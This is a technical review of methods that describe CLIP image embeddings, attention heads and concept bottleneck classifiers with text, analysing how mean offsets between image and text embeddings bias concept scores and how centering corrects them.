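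In the user study, participants saw twenty ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly, each with the six most important concepts from two methods. They rated relevance to the image, relevance to the prediction and informativeness from 1 to 5. SpLiCE scored significantly higher than two earlier concept-based methods on relevance to the image and on informativeness. The study measured only plausibility and left out misclassified images, where an explanation would be most useful and hardest to judge by eye.

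### Words rebuild the embedding no better than random vectors

Bhalla and colleagues compared their vocabulary with 15,000 random directions and with two dictionaries of the same size learned from MSCOCO, one from images and one from captions. The words did significantly better than all three in zero-shot classification. But they were often no better than the random directions as measured by the cosine between the rebuilt and original embeddings.

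Random directions are a surprisingly strong baseline. Among 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the ten closest to a given embedding have an average cosine of about 0.15 with it. These ten are nearly orthogonal to one another, so each captures a mostly different part of the embedding, and their unweighted sum has a cosine of about 0.44 with it. The best words for an image probably have higher individual cosines, but they overlap, as "lake" and "pond" do, so each additional word helps less.

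Adding the image mean also brings the dictionaries' results closer together. With an image mean of length 0.55, even a decomposition with no words would have an average cosine of 0.55 with the original. These two effects make the tie less surprising, but they do not explain what is in the part of the embedding that the words miss.

Bhalla and colleagues think the part of the embedding missing from the decomposition is mostly "non-semantic 'noise'", such as lighting or camera position, which would violate their second condition. On this view, the words capture the picture's meaning, so accuracy stays high and the low cosine is harmless. They also found that cutting the vocabulary from 10,000 words to 5,000 lowered accuracy but left the cosine unchanged, as expected if the missing part had little to do with words.

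The rival explanation is that images contain meaningful content that text directions are poorly suited to represent. High zero-shot accuracy cannot rule this out, because a zero-shot classifier depends only on the part of the image embedding that lies along differences between the embeddings of class phrases. A dictionary of words reconstructs that part well. If the rest encoded a dog's posture or the texture of its coat, losing it might not change the classification.

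Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for the rival view with a theorem in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. Suppose image embeddings are mixtures of true concept directions, and the best linear combinations of the fixed vocabulary miss these directions by at least δ. Then the total error in rebuilding the embeddings from the vocabulary is at least δ times a measure of how much the images vary along their weakest concept.

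This theorem probably does not apply to SpLiCE as intended, because the theorem allows combinations of any number of words, with positive or negative weights. If 15,000 word embeddings span all 512 dimensions, which is very likely, every direction exactly equals some combination of them. Then δ is zero and the theorem guarantees no error. SpLiCE is actually limited by using few words and never giving them negative weights.

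*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes one of these limits better, using geometry. All the nonnegative combinations of a set of directions form a cone, and a vector outside the cone has no exact decomposition however many of the directions one uses. The modality gap can place image embeddings outside the cone formed by the words. The paper also points out that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings equally well, so the size of the error does not show which dictionary is meaningful. The tie with random directions is therefore only weak evidence against the words, and a lower error than random directions would also have been weak evidence in their favor.

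In an experiment, Zhao and colleagues also found the main directions in which ImageNet embeddings vary and rotated them so that each image depended mainly on a few. These directions rebuilt the embeddings much better than SpLiCE did with a comparable number of concepts. But Zhao and colleagues derived them from image embeddings and allowed negative weights, so they would probably rebuild the embeddings better than SpLiCE's words even if every word pointed in exactly the right direction.

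### How to tell noise from missing content

A direct test would replace each word's embedding with the average centered embedding of images that show the same concept, while keeping the number of concepts and the restriction to positive weights unchanged. If the missing part is noise, the rebuilt embeddings should hardly improve. A large improvement would mean that the text directions were the problem, although averaging photographs also brings in typical backgrounds, which the test would have to control for.

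A second test would train a classifier on the remainder to recognise things that people can see in the picture, such as the number of objects or the species of a bird. Noise would not help the classifier do this. The test needs a control, because a list of ten words leaves out some meaning even with a perfect vocabulary. Captions could serve as the control, since their embeddings come from the text encoder and the difference between encoders cannot affect their decomposition. If captions and images left similar remainders at the same number of words, sparsity would be the likely cause. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) already applies SpLiCE's procedure to text embeddings to compare class prompts before and after training.

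Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers on original image embeddings, then tested them on embeddings rebuilt from words. Unlike a zero-shot classifier, these classifiers can use any direction in the embedding. On CIFAR100, the score was 0.97 with the originals and 0.96 with three words per image. On MIT States, which shows objects in different conditions, it was 0.883 both with the originals and with four words per image. This supports the noise explanation, at least for these categories. But most of them have short names that a vocabulary of frequent words is likely to contain. The difficulty with ImageNet's bird and dog breeds suggests that finer distinctions get lost.

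Dhimoïla and colleagues, however, found that subtracting the means from embeddings rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder left the image and text distributions almost as far apart as before. Such a mismatch would make word embeddings poorly suited to reconstructing image embeddings, even after SpLiCE's alignment. Both explanations could be true, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes.

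### Rotating the vocabulary

Peirone and colleagues accept the rival explanation, arguing that image and text embeddings have different geometries, so no sum of words can fully reconstruct an image embedding. Their method, GRACE, is designed to preserve the similarities between images rather than reconstruct each embedding exactly.

GRACE first computes the cosine between the image and every word. A small neural network multiplies each cosine by a number between 0 and 1, which reduces the pile-up of synonyms, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights w_j that add up to 1. The rebuilt embedding is

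z̃ = Σⱼ w_j Q c_j

where c_j is now the plain, uncentered word embedding and Q is a learned orthogonal matrix. Multiplying by Q rotates the whole vocabulary together and keeps every angle between words the same. Training has two main goals. Each rebuilt embedding should be closer to its own original than to other images, and the cosine between any two rebuilt embeddings should match the cosine between their originals. Further terms encourage short lists and, using category labels, similar weights for images of the same kind.

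A rotation can do part of what centering does. If the image mean and the text mean have about the same length, some rotation maps one onto the other and removes the mean offset. But a rotation can't change the shape of the word distribution, so it can't correct a mismatch in shape. It also doesn't affect the first step, which compares images with unrotated words and so includes the constant bias towards some of them. With GRACE's softmax setting, an advantage of 0.05 at that step multiplies a word's weight by about 2.7. The small network could learn to compensate for this, but it isn't directly trained to.

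The most informative experiment for the puzzle compares ways of moving the word embeddings, using videos and a different image-text model, Perception Encoder. The first measure is how often the rebuilt embeddings lead to the same choice as the originals when matching a description to one of five clips. The second is the correlation between human judgments of how similar two videos are and the similarity of their word weights.

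| Change to the word directions | Agreement with original choices | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 0.539 |
| Rotation | 77.9% | 0.510 |
| Any linear map | 79.9% | 0.483 |
| Small neural network | 80.4% | 0.479 |

A rotation gains 10.8 percentage points of agreement, most of the 12.9 that an unrestricted linear map gains. So the same words preserve more information once they are rotated, which is some support for the rival explanation. But GRACE doesn't center the embeddings, so the full mean offset lowers agreement in the first row. The rotation's gain may only be what SpLiCE gets by subtracting the means. Repeating the comparison with centered embeddings would show whether a rotation still improves agreement.

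The last column shows that the more freely the words can move, the less their weights agree with human judgments. If training moves a direction away from the embedding of "kitchen", the direction keeps the label "kitchen", but the label is less certain to fit.

GRACE preserves more of the image embedding than SpLiCE does on still images. Classification from its rebuilt embeddings is correct for 48.0% of ImageNet images, against 42.9% for SpLiCE, and matches CLIP's own prediction 60.2% of the time, against 51.3%. The choice of vocabulary does not explain this, since GRACE did almost as well with words from LAION. But Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE on ImageNet with its category labels, while SpLiCE has no training stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rotation or of the new goals.

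They also report that deleting the most heavily weighted concept sharply changes SpLiCE's estimate of the similarity between two videos, but only slightly changes GRACE's. They consider GRACE's smaller change a strength because the videos still have much in common, but one could equally read it as a weakness. If a word matters to what the embedding represents, removing it should have an effect, and SpLiCE's glasses edit relied on that.

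Choosing words by reconstruction alone can also pick words that have little to do with one another. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *From Weights to Concepts* for a greedy relative of the lasso. They keep SpLiCE's centering and add a bonus for words related to those already on the list. This makes lists easier to read, but it could also hide a real mixture of unrelated concepts.

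### Learning new concept directions

Ozdemir and colleagues give up rebuilding the image embedding altogether. Their method, EZPC, explains why CLIP prefers one class to another. It learns a direction a_j for each concept phrase and scores image v against class phrase t_k by

score = Σⱼ (v·a_j)(t_k·a_j)

Each term is the contribution of one concept, and it is large when both the image and the class lie strongly along that concept's direction. The directions start as the embeddings of the phrases. Training then balances staying close to those embeddings against reproducing CLIP's own class probabilities.

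On 100 ImageNet categories, EZPC scored 0.682, close to CLIP's 0.693. With the original phrase embeddings and no training, accuracy was 0.013 on the 80 training categories and zero on the other 20. Ozdemir and colleagues conclude that the raw embeddings cannot reproduce CLIP's similarities. The average of the phrase embeddings explains this failure more simply than the view that text directions cannot express image content.

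Write each phrase embedding as the average μ plus its own part b_j. Since the b_j average to zero, the score over m phrases becomes

m (v·μ)(t_k·μ) + Σⱼ (v·b_j)(t_k·b_j)

In the first term, only t_k·μ differs between classes, so the term favours the same class for nearly every image. The term is large because the phrases have an average cosine of 0.69 with one another, so μ accounts for about 69% of their squared length. A classifier that always chose the same one of the 80 training categories would be right for 1 in 80 images from those categories (0.0125) and for none of the others. Ozdemir and colleagues measured almost exactly these accuracies. Centering the phrases before computing the scores would test this explanation.

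EZPC is designed to preserve only comparisons with class phrases, so it would ignore visual content that no class phrase reflects, whether or not that content was noise. Its results therefore do not establish what SpLiCE's words leave out. But the experiments do show that accuracy is only loosely tied to the meaning of the labels. When Ozdemir and colleagues put more emphasis on reproducing CLIP's probabilities, accuracy rose slightly, but unrelated concepts began to appear among the top explanations.

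The removal test for EZPC has the same limitation. Deleting the ten most important concepts changed 16.9% of predictions, and deleting ten random ones changed 1.4%. The top directions clearly affect EZPC's score, but the test can't show whether they are named correctly, because the result would be the same if every name were wrong.

Ozdemir and colleagues say that the names remain valid because the learned directions have an average cosine of 0.65 with the phrases they started from. But two different phrases in the vocabulary have an average cosine of 0.69, so a learned direction is, on average, no closer to its own phrase than that phrase is to another. The names could still be right. If training moved all the directions by a similar amount, their cosines with the original phrases would fall, but the differences between concepts could remain. One could check this by centering the learned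 directions and the phrases separately, then counting how often a direction is still closest to its own phrase.

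## Text descriptions of attention heads

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses text to label the attention heads of CLIP's image encoder, whereas SpLiCE describes individual images. It selects texts for each head by how much their scores with that head vary across images. A constant offset on the image side doesn't affect this variation, but one on the text side can.

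### Splitting an embedding into layers, heads and patches

The image encoders in this work are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector. They add one more vector, the class token, which gathers information for the final embedding. Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. First, several attention heads run in parallel, each copying information from some vectors to others. Then a small network called an MLP transforms each vector separately.

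Both steps add their result to the existing vector. The final class token is therefore its starting value plus everything the layers added to it, and a fixed linear projection turns it into the CLIP embedding:

v = c₀ + Σ_l m_l + Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i c_{i,l,h}

Here c₀ comes from the starting value, m_l comes from the MLP in layer l, and c_{i,l,h} is what head h in layer l copies from patch i. All the terms are projected into CLIP's shared space, so each can be compared with any text embedding by a dot product. Summing c_{i,l,h} over patches gives the contribution of one head, and summing over layers and heads instead gives the contribution of one patch.

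Before CLIP rescales its embeddings to length 1, the image mean splits in the same way into the components' average outputs, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each head's share is a constant vector, c_avg, that is part of its output for every image.

To find out which components matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of images. This keeps the component's share of the image mean and removes only what it contributes to a particular image. Setting the output to zero would also shift every embedding by the same vector, which could change the ranking of classes by itself. They replaced all the MLP outputs at once in three OpenCLIP models and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

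| Model, from smallest to largest | Original | MLPs replaced by their averages | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

They then replaced the attention layers, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell sharply. The last four attention layers therefore contribute most of what distinguishes one image's embedding from another's. The test covers only direct contributions to the final sum, because this kind of mean ablation doesn't change the input that early layers supply to later ones.

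### How TEXTSPAN chooses its descriptions

TEXTSPAN is the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues designed to label a head. It resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, but it can choose only directions that belong to texts. It starts with the head's outputs c_k for many images and a pool of candidate texts, and proceeds as follows:

1. Project each text embedding onto the head's output space, which contains the directions in which the head's outputs lie. Call the projected text r_j.
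2. Compute the dot product r_j·c_k for every text and image, and choose the text whose dot products have the highest variance across images.
3. Remove the chosen text's direction from all the head outputs and all the projected texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is long enough.

For example, suppose a head writes along two axes, colour and shape, and its outputs for four images are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "red ball" at (0.8, 0.6) and "round" at (0, 1). Their variances are:

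| Text | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 4 | 0 |
| "red ball" | 2.92 | 0.36 |
| "round" | 1 | 1 |

TEXTSPAN chooses "red" first. It then removes the colour axis from everything, which reduces "red ball" to (0, 0.6), so it chooses "round" second.

In ViT-L, many lists have a clear theme. One head's first five descriptions are a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Another head's first five mention six subjects, four people and the numbers 3, 10 and fifteen. Other lists have no obvious theme, such as one that includes Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race and urban street fashion.

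Variance has no sign, so a label identifies an axis but not which way the head's output moves along it. A head whose output moves away from "red" for red pictures could get the same label as one whose output moves towards it.

### Why a constant image offset makes no difference

Add the same vector g to every output of a head. The dot product with text j becomes

r_j·(c_k + g) = r_j·c_k + r_j·g

The last term is the same for every image, so the variance does not change and TEXTSPAN chooses the same text. If u is the chosen text's direction, scaled to length 1, removing it leaves

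[c_k − (u·c_k)u] + [g − (u·g)u]

The first bracket is what would have remained without the offset, and the second is again the same for every image, so the offset doesn't change the result of the next iteration or any later one. In the example, adding (0, 5) to all four outputs changes the dot products for "round" from 1, −1, 1, −1 to 6, 4, 6, 4, but their variance is still 1.

The argument assumes that g does not change the head's output space, since step 1 projects the texts onto that space. This assumption is reasonable for a constant that the head itself writes.

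The invariance is not quite exact because of layer normalization. OpenCLIP normalizes the class token before the final projection, which rescales it by a factor that depends on the image. Gandelsman and colleagues apply the same factor to each head's contribution, so a constant in that contribution has a slightly different length for each image. If the factor varied by 5%, a constant of length 1 could add up to 0.05 to the standard deviation of a text's dot products. Normalization also has additive terms, which they divide equally among the attention terms, so each head in ViT-L gets only 1/384 of them.

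### What can still change the labels

A component shared by all the texts can change the labels. Write t_j = μT + b_j as before, with all vectors projected onto the head's output space. For a head output c, the variance across images is

Var(c·t_j) = Var(c·μT) + 2 Cov(c·μT, c·b_j) + Var(c·b_j)

The first term is the same for every text. The covariance differs between texts and raises the scores of those whose distinctive part b_j rises and falls with the text mean over the images. In the two-axis example, let the distinctive part of "blue" be (−0.4, 0) and that of "round" be (0.2, 0.6). On these parts alone, "blue" scores 0.64 and "round" scores 0.52. If both texts also share the component (0.5, 0), "round" scores 2.32 and "blue" scores 0.04.

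This is the reverse of ranking words for a single image, where subtracting the image mean, but not the text mean, could change the order. The published version of TEXTSPAN does not subtract the text mean, which is probably large because many of the candidate descriptions begin with phrases such as "Image with" or "Photo taken in".

The effect weakens as the algorithm proceeds, because each round also removes some of the shared component. If every pair of texts has a cosine of ρ, the cosine between the remaining texts after n rounds is ρ/(1 + nρ). Ozdemir and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.69 for their concept phrases. From that starting value, the cosine falls to 0.41 after one round and 0.09 after ten. The effect is therefore strongest for the first few descriptions, which people use to name the head. Running TEXTSPAN with and without text centering would show how many of these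 descriptions change.

The length of the projected text embedding also matters, because the variance of r_j·c equals ‖r_j‖² times the variance of the head's outputs along r_j's direction. If only 40% of the length of "red" remained after projection, its first-round variance would fall from 4 to 0.64. It would then rank below "round", which has a variance of 1, even though the head varies more with colour than with shape. This effect is partly desirable, since a text whose embedding lies mostly outside the output space has little to do with the head. But text embeddings can also lie outside it because of features specific to text, such as phrasing.

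In later rounds, texts that resemble an earlier choice are at a disadvantage because little of their length remains. Once "red" has been chosen, the remainder of "red ball" points in the same direction as "round" and would explain as much new variance, but it scores 0.36 while "round" scores 1. The selection rule therefore does not always maximize explained variance, which is the goal Gandelsman and colleagues set.

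A head's labels can only come from the candidate pool, which for Gandelsman and colleagues was 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. After seeing its first suggestions, they asked for more examples of particular patterns, such as colours and letters. A head that responds to one of these properties can easily get five matching labels, but a head that responds to something missing from the pool gets whichever descriptions come closest. Gandelsman and colleagues give missing descriptions as one possible reason why some heads have no clear role. They also suggest that some heads may not represent a coherent property, or may do so only in combination with others.

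Residual mismatch can also affect the choice, because a concept may point in different directions in images and in text. Suppose a head's outputs vary only along the direction that distinguishes red images from others, and the text "red" has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction. The text then captures only a quarter of the variance (0.5²), and a less accurate description may capture more. Centering can't fix this because the error isn't constant.

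### Rebuilding embeddings from the descriptions

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the descriptions by projecting the output of each of the 64 heads in ViT-L's last four layers onto the space spanned by its chosen texts. They replaced the outputs of all the MLPs and earlier attention layers with their averages. With 60 texts per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. Replacing the MLP outputs alone reduced accuracy to 74.12%, so the projection accounts for only part of the loss.

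They present this as reducing a 768-dimensional vector to 60 dimensions. However, according to Gentile and colleagues, the matrix through which each of these heads writes its output has rank 64, so the outputs already vary in only about 64 dimensions. Almost any 60 independent directions in that space would preserve most of the information. The results with shorter lists are more informative. ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60, so they fit the heads' outputs better than arbitrary directions do.

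A larger pool of 28,767 descriptions written for specific ImageNet classes gave even higher accuracy with short lists, but about the same accuracy with 60 texts, the length at which accuracy is highest. The choice of pool therefore has little effect on the best accuracy, even though it determines the names given to the heads.

The formula for explained variance subtracts each head's average output, but the published pseudocode uses the uncentered outputs and starts the reconstruction from zero, so it keeps only the part of the average that lies in the span of the chosen texts. An implementation that subtracts the average first and restores it at the end would choose the same texts but keep the whole average. The difference is probably small with 60 texts, but with ten, losing part of the average could shift the class scores and lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to label quality.

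### Removing heads by their labels

If the labels describe what heads do, removing the heads labelled with a property should make the model less sensitive to that property. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on the Waterbirds dataset, where CLIP tends to misclassify birds shown against the wrong background. They read the descriptions, assigned each head a role by hand, and removed all the heads associated with locations. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

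| Model | Original | Location heads removed | Best random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Removing the labelled heads from ViT-L raised worst-group accuracy from 48% to 73%. Removing random heads raised it by at most 10 points, so about 15 of the 25 points are specific to the labelled heads. In the other two models, removing the labelled heads gained only 5 or 6 points more than removing random ones.

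It is unclear whether removing the heads preserved their averages. Gandelsman and colleagues call the removal mean ablation in the main text but write in one appendix caption that they set the heads' direct effects to zero. Zeroing would also remove the heads' share of the image mean and could shift every image towards "landbird" or "waterbird".

The detailed results for ViT-L make this an unlikely explanation for the whole gain:

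| Bird and background | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Removing the heads raised accuracy for both kinds of bird on the mismatched background and barely changed it on the matching one. A constant shift towards one class would have raised accuracy for one kind and lowered it for the other. Accuracy on the same two mismatched groups also improved in ViT-B and ViT-H. This is good evidence that the removed heads carry information about the background. It supports the themes that people read into the lists, but it does not test the individual descriptions or show whether a head really distinguishes Cyprus from Alberta.

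### Later tests of head labels

Madasu, Lal and Howard (*Pruning the Paradox*, 2025) measured how consistent each head's descriptions are. They ran TEXTSPAN on six CLIP models, had ChatGPT name the common theme of each head's five descriptions, and asked three language models whether each description fits the theme. A head's score, from 0 to 5, is the number of descriptions that all three judged to fit. The language models' judgments agreed well with one researcher's on 100 descriptions.

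They then disabled the consistent heads (those with a score of 5) and, separately, the inconsistent ones (those with a score of 0 or 1). In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.2% to 51.7% without the consistent heads and to 65.4% without the inconsistent ones. Disabling the same number of random heads did less damage than disabling the consistent ones. But the difference was small in larger models, and in one ViT-B-16 trained on LAION data, disabling the inconsistent heads lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more than disabling the consistent ones.

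These results suggest that heads with consistent labels are often important, but like EZPC's removal test, they do not show whether the labels are correct. Madasu and colleagues set the heads' attention weights to zero, which also removes the heads' average outputs and so shifts all the embeddings. That shift may cause some of the damage.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi compared text labels with labels obtained without a text encoder in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024). They extended the decomposition to image encoders that have no matching text encoder, such as DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT. For each component, they trained a linear map into CLIP's image space so that the mapped contributions would approximately sum to CLIP's embedding of the same image. A penalty kept the maps close to rotations, to preserve the relative importance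 of features within each component.

DeiT is trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so its final layer has a vector for each of the 1,000 classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TEXTSPAN with these vectors to get ten reference labels for each component. They then mapped the components into CLIP space and ran TEXTSPAN again with CLIP's embeddings of the class names. On average, 18.5% of the labels matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the penalty and 8% with a single map for all components. Random choices would match about 1% of the time.

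In the paper's example, the reference labels for one component were mostly indoor objects and places, such as a wardrobe, a desk and a library. The text labels from CLIP included exact matches ("bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen") but also errors ("snorkel", "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier"). Either a text-side bias or an imperfect map could cause such errors. Using CLIP's average image embedding for each class instead of its name would help to separate these causes, because it would remove the text from the comparison while keeping the same map.

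Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that components and features often do not correspond one to one, since several components may encode the same feature and one component may encode several. They therefore rank components by their importance for a given feature instead of assigning each component a fixed role. The concentration in the last layers is not universal either. Removing the last few layers quickly reduced accuracy to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but encoders trained on ImageNet lost accuracy gradually and reached zero only after more than half their layers were removed.

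Gentile and colleagues label heads without images. They break the matrix that produces a head's output into its main directions and describe each direction with a few concepts, after correcting for the modality gap as SpLiCE does. For one head in layer 22 of ViT-L, the strongest direction gave "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". TEXTSPAN's first four descriptions for the head with the same number are about winter, spring, autumn and summer. This agreement suggests that the seasonal theme does not come from the choice of images or the lack of text centering. But both methods use CLIP's text encoder, so they could still share errors from residual mismatch.

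### Raw scores for a single head or patch

Since head and patch contributions lie in the shared space, it is tempting to label one directly with the text that has the highest dot product. For a head's output on one image, this score is

c·t_j = c_avg·t_j + (c − c_avg)·t_j

The first term is the same bias towards particular words, but here it comes from the head's average output. In the two-axis example, the first image's output, (2, 1), scores 2 with "red" and 1 with "round". Adding the constant (0, 5) leaves the score for "red" at 2 and raises the score for "round" to 6, but TEXTSPAN would still choose "red" first.

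Gandelsman and colleagues use raw scores of this kind to show which of a head's descriptions is most similar to its output for a particular image. They also use them to find the images that score highest with a head's top description, and in most cases these images match the description. The second use is safer because a constant in the head's output doesn't affect how images rank for a single text.

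They draw a heatmap of how strongly each image patch contributes to a text's score. Comparing patches for one text is like ranking images for one word, so here the text mean causes the problem. They therefore subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class descriptions, which is equivalent to subtracting those texts' average embedding. The corrected heatmaps correctly labelled 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they tested. The correction doesn't remove the average contribution from each position in the image, so a patch near the centre may still score highly for classes whose objects usually appear there.

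Generative models allow a practical comparison of raw scores with methods that fit a head's variation. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) describes heads in language models and in vision-language models such as LLaVA, which writes text about images. It replaces CLIP text embeddings with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The algorithm chooses the token whose vector has the largest sum of absolute dot products over all examples, refits the weights of all the chosen tokens, and repeats.

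Unlike variance, this total can change when a constant is added to every output. In the two-axis example, it is 8 for "red" and 4 for "round", but adding (0, 5) to every output raises "round" to 20. The pseudocode does not subtract a mean, so a constant offset can change which token the algorithm chooses first.

Basile and colleagues find the heads for a concept by restricting the list to words for that concept and ranking heads by the share of each head's variance that these words explain. As a baseline, they rank heads by their average raw score with the same words. They reversed the sign of the top eight heads in LLaVA and counted colour words in its captions. The count fell to 27% of normal with the variance ranking and did not change with the baseline. For words about sentiment, the count fell to 10% of normal with the variance ranking and rose to 123% with the baseline. The baseline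 did about as well as the variance ranking in one of the tests on toxic text. The two rankings also differ in more than their treatment of constants, so the offset may explain only part of the difference in results.

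## Concept scores in concept bottleneck models

SpLiCE and TEXTSPAN describe an embedding or an attention head after the model has computed it. A concept bottleneck model makes concepts part of the classifier. It first computes a score for each concept on a list, such as "a red head" or "black wingtips", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The second step is usually linear, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to a prediction. This explanation can be wrong even when the contributions are calculated correctly, for example if the score for "a red head" is high for birds without one.

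### From human labels to CLIP scores

The original concept bottleneck models, from 2020, learned from images that people had labelled with every concept on the list. Few datasets have such labels. One that does is CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species annotated with 312 attributes. Concept scores from CLIP can replace the labels. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 models of this family, 28 of which use CLIP.

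The simplest design feeds the raw scores to a linear classifier. For an image with embedding v, as *AdaCBM* (2024) describes it, the score of concept j is s_j = cos(v, t_j), and the score of class k is

Σⱼ W_kj s_j + β_k

Training usually keeps both CLIP encoders fixed and fits only the weights W_kj and the intercepts β_k. The contribution of concept j to class k is W_kj s_j. This design assumes that the length of the image embedding's projection onto a concept's text embedding can reflect whether the concept is present, as *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) states.

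Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a bottleneck to an already trained image model. Each concept gets a vector c_j in the model's embedding space, and an image with embedding v gets the score v·c_j / ‖c_j‖² for that concept. The vector can be the direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier trained to separate images with the concept from images without it. If the image model is CLIP's, the vector can instead be the text embedding of the concept's name. When the text embeddings are scaled to length 1, this score equals the raw score.

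On CIFAR100, the post-hoc model classified 60.0% of images correctly with text vectors and 52.0% with vectors from example images, compared with 70.1% for the original model. The text version had 527 concepts and the image version had 170, so this difference in accuracy doesn't show that text gives better vectors.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP only during training. GPT-3, a language model, generates the concepts, and CLIP scores every training image against each one. A new linear layer on top of any image model then learns to produce outputs that rise and fall with those scores. For each concept, the training loss rescales the outputs and the CLIP scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images, cubes them to give more weight to images with high scores, and takes the cosine between the two. A sparse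 linear classifier with an intercept makes the final prediction, using 25 to 35 concepts per class.

A later variant builds the bottleneck from features learned without text and names them afterwards.

### The intercept absorbs the offset

Let o_j be the average score of concept j over the training images. In the earlier four-term expansion, it consists of the two terms that do not depend on the image. The score of an image is then s_j = o_j + d_j, where d_j is the difference from the average, and the score of class k becomes

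Σⱼ W_kj s_j + β_k = Σⱼ W_kj d_j + (β_k + Σⱼ W_kj o_j)

The last bracket is the same for every image, so it is just another intercept. A classifier that uses raw scores therefore has an equivalent that uses centered scores, with the same weights and predictions. Yuksekgonul and Oikarinen both penalize large weights but not large intercepts, so training does not favor either version. Accuracy does not depend on the size of the offsets, so it can't be used to detect them.

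This argument fails for a classifier without an intercept. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) fits such a classifier to measure how much class information concept scores carry, leaving out the intercept so that all classes score equally when there is no concept evidence. This works if a score of zero means no evidence. A raw CLIP score of zero doesn't mean that, and the same classifier fitted on raw CLIP scores would generally score some classes higher than others for an exactly average image.

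The offsets matter again as soon as someone reads the scores. Suppose a classifier gives "striped" and "grass" the same weight for the class "zebra":

| Concept | Average score | Score of this image | Weight | Weight × score | Weight × difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "striped" | 0.16 | 0.22 | 20 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| "grass" | 0.26 | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 | −0.2 |

The raw contributions, with an intercept of −9, and the centered contributions, with an intercept of −0.6, both give "zebra" a score of 0.4. But the raw contributions make "grass" look like the main reason for the prediction, although this image's grass score is slightly below average and raising it to the average would increase the "zebra" score. A list of the top concepts has the same fault because it puts "grass" first. A threshold of 0.24 would count "grass" as present and "striped" as absent.

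### A threshold that removes "legs"

The label-free model avoids this problem in its concept layer, because shifting each concept's scores to a mean of 0 removes any constant added to them. But Oikarinen and colleagues also use raw scores in an earlier step, to delete concepts that are missing from the training images. They average each concept's five highest CLIP scores and delete the concept if the average is below a cut-off, which they set by hand at 0.25 for CIFAR-10.

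CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten classes, including dogs, horses and deer. The cut-off deleted the concepts "legs" and "long legs" but kept "a bed" and "a coffee mug", though the researchers note that beds do not appear in the dataset. A later filter removed the bed and mug concepts by checking, on normalized scores, how well the new layer had learned each concept.

A low offset for "legs" would explain its deletion, but so would CLIP's difficulty with details in small pictures. Comparing each concept's five highest scores with its average would help distinguish these explanations. Accuracy shows no sign of a problem here either. On ImageNet, it was 71.89% with all the filters and 71.92% without this one.

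*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives further evidence that raw scores don't put concepts on a common scale. Its model learns which concepts to switch on for each image. Among concepts that describe the whole image, it switched on those with higher CLIP scores more often, but at the finer level it most often switched on those with intermediate scores. The switches are an imperfect standard because the model learns them to classify images, so it may switch off a concept that is present but doesn't help with classification.

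### Measuring scores against their average

Replacing the contribution W_kj s_j with W_kj (s_j − o_j) fixes this, as in the last column of the zebra table. The new contributions add up to the difference between this image's score for class k and the average image's score for that class. In the example, they add up to 1.0, since the "zebra" score is 0.4 for this image and −0.6 for the average image. The weights stay the same, so the model doesn't need retraining.

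Oikarinen and colleagues calculate contributions this way, from normalized scores. A concept that scores below its average can then support a prediction through a negative weight, and they show it as "NOT" followed by the concept. For example, "a red head" contributed most to classifying one photograph as a red-headed woodpecker, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also helped. Kazmierczak and colleagues rank concepts with DeepSHAP, a general method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. For a linear classifier, it also gives the weight times the difference between the concept's score and its average over a set of reference images.

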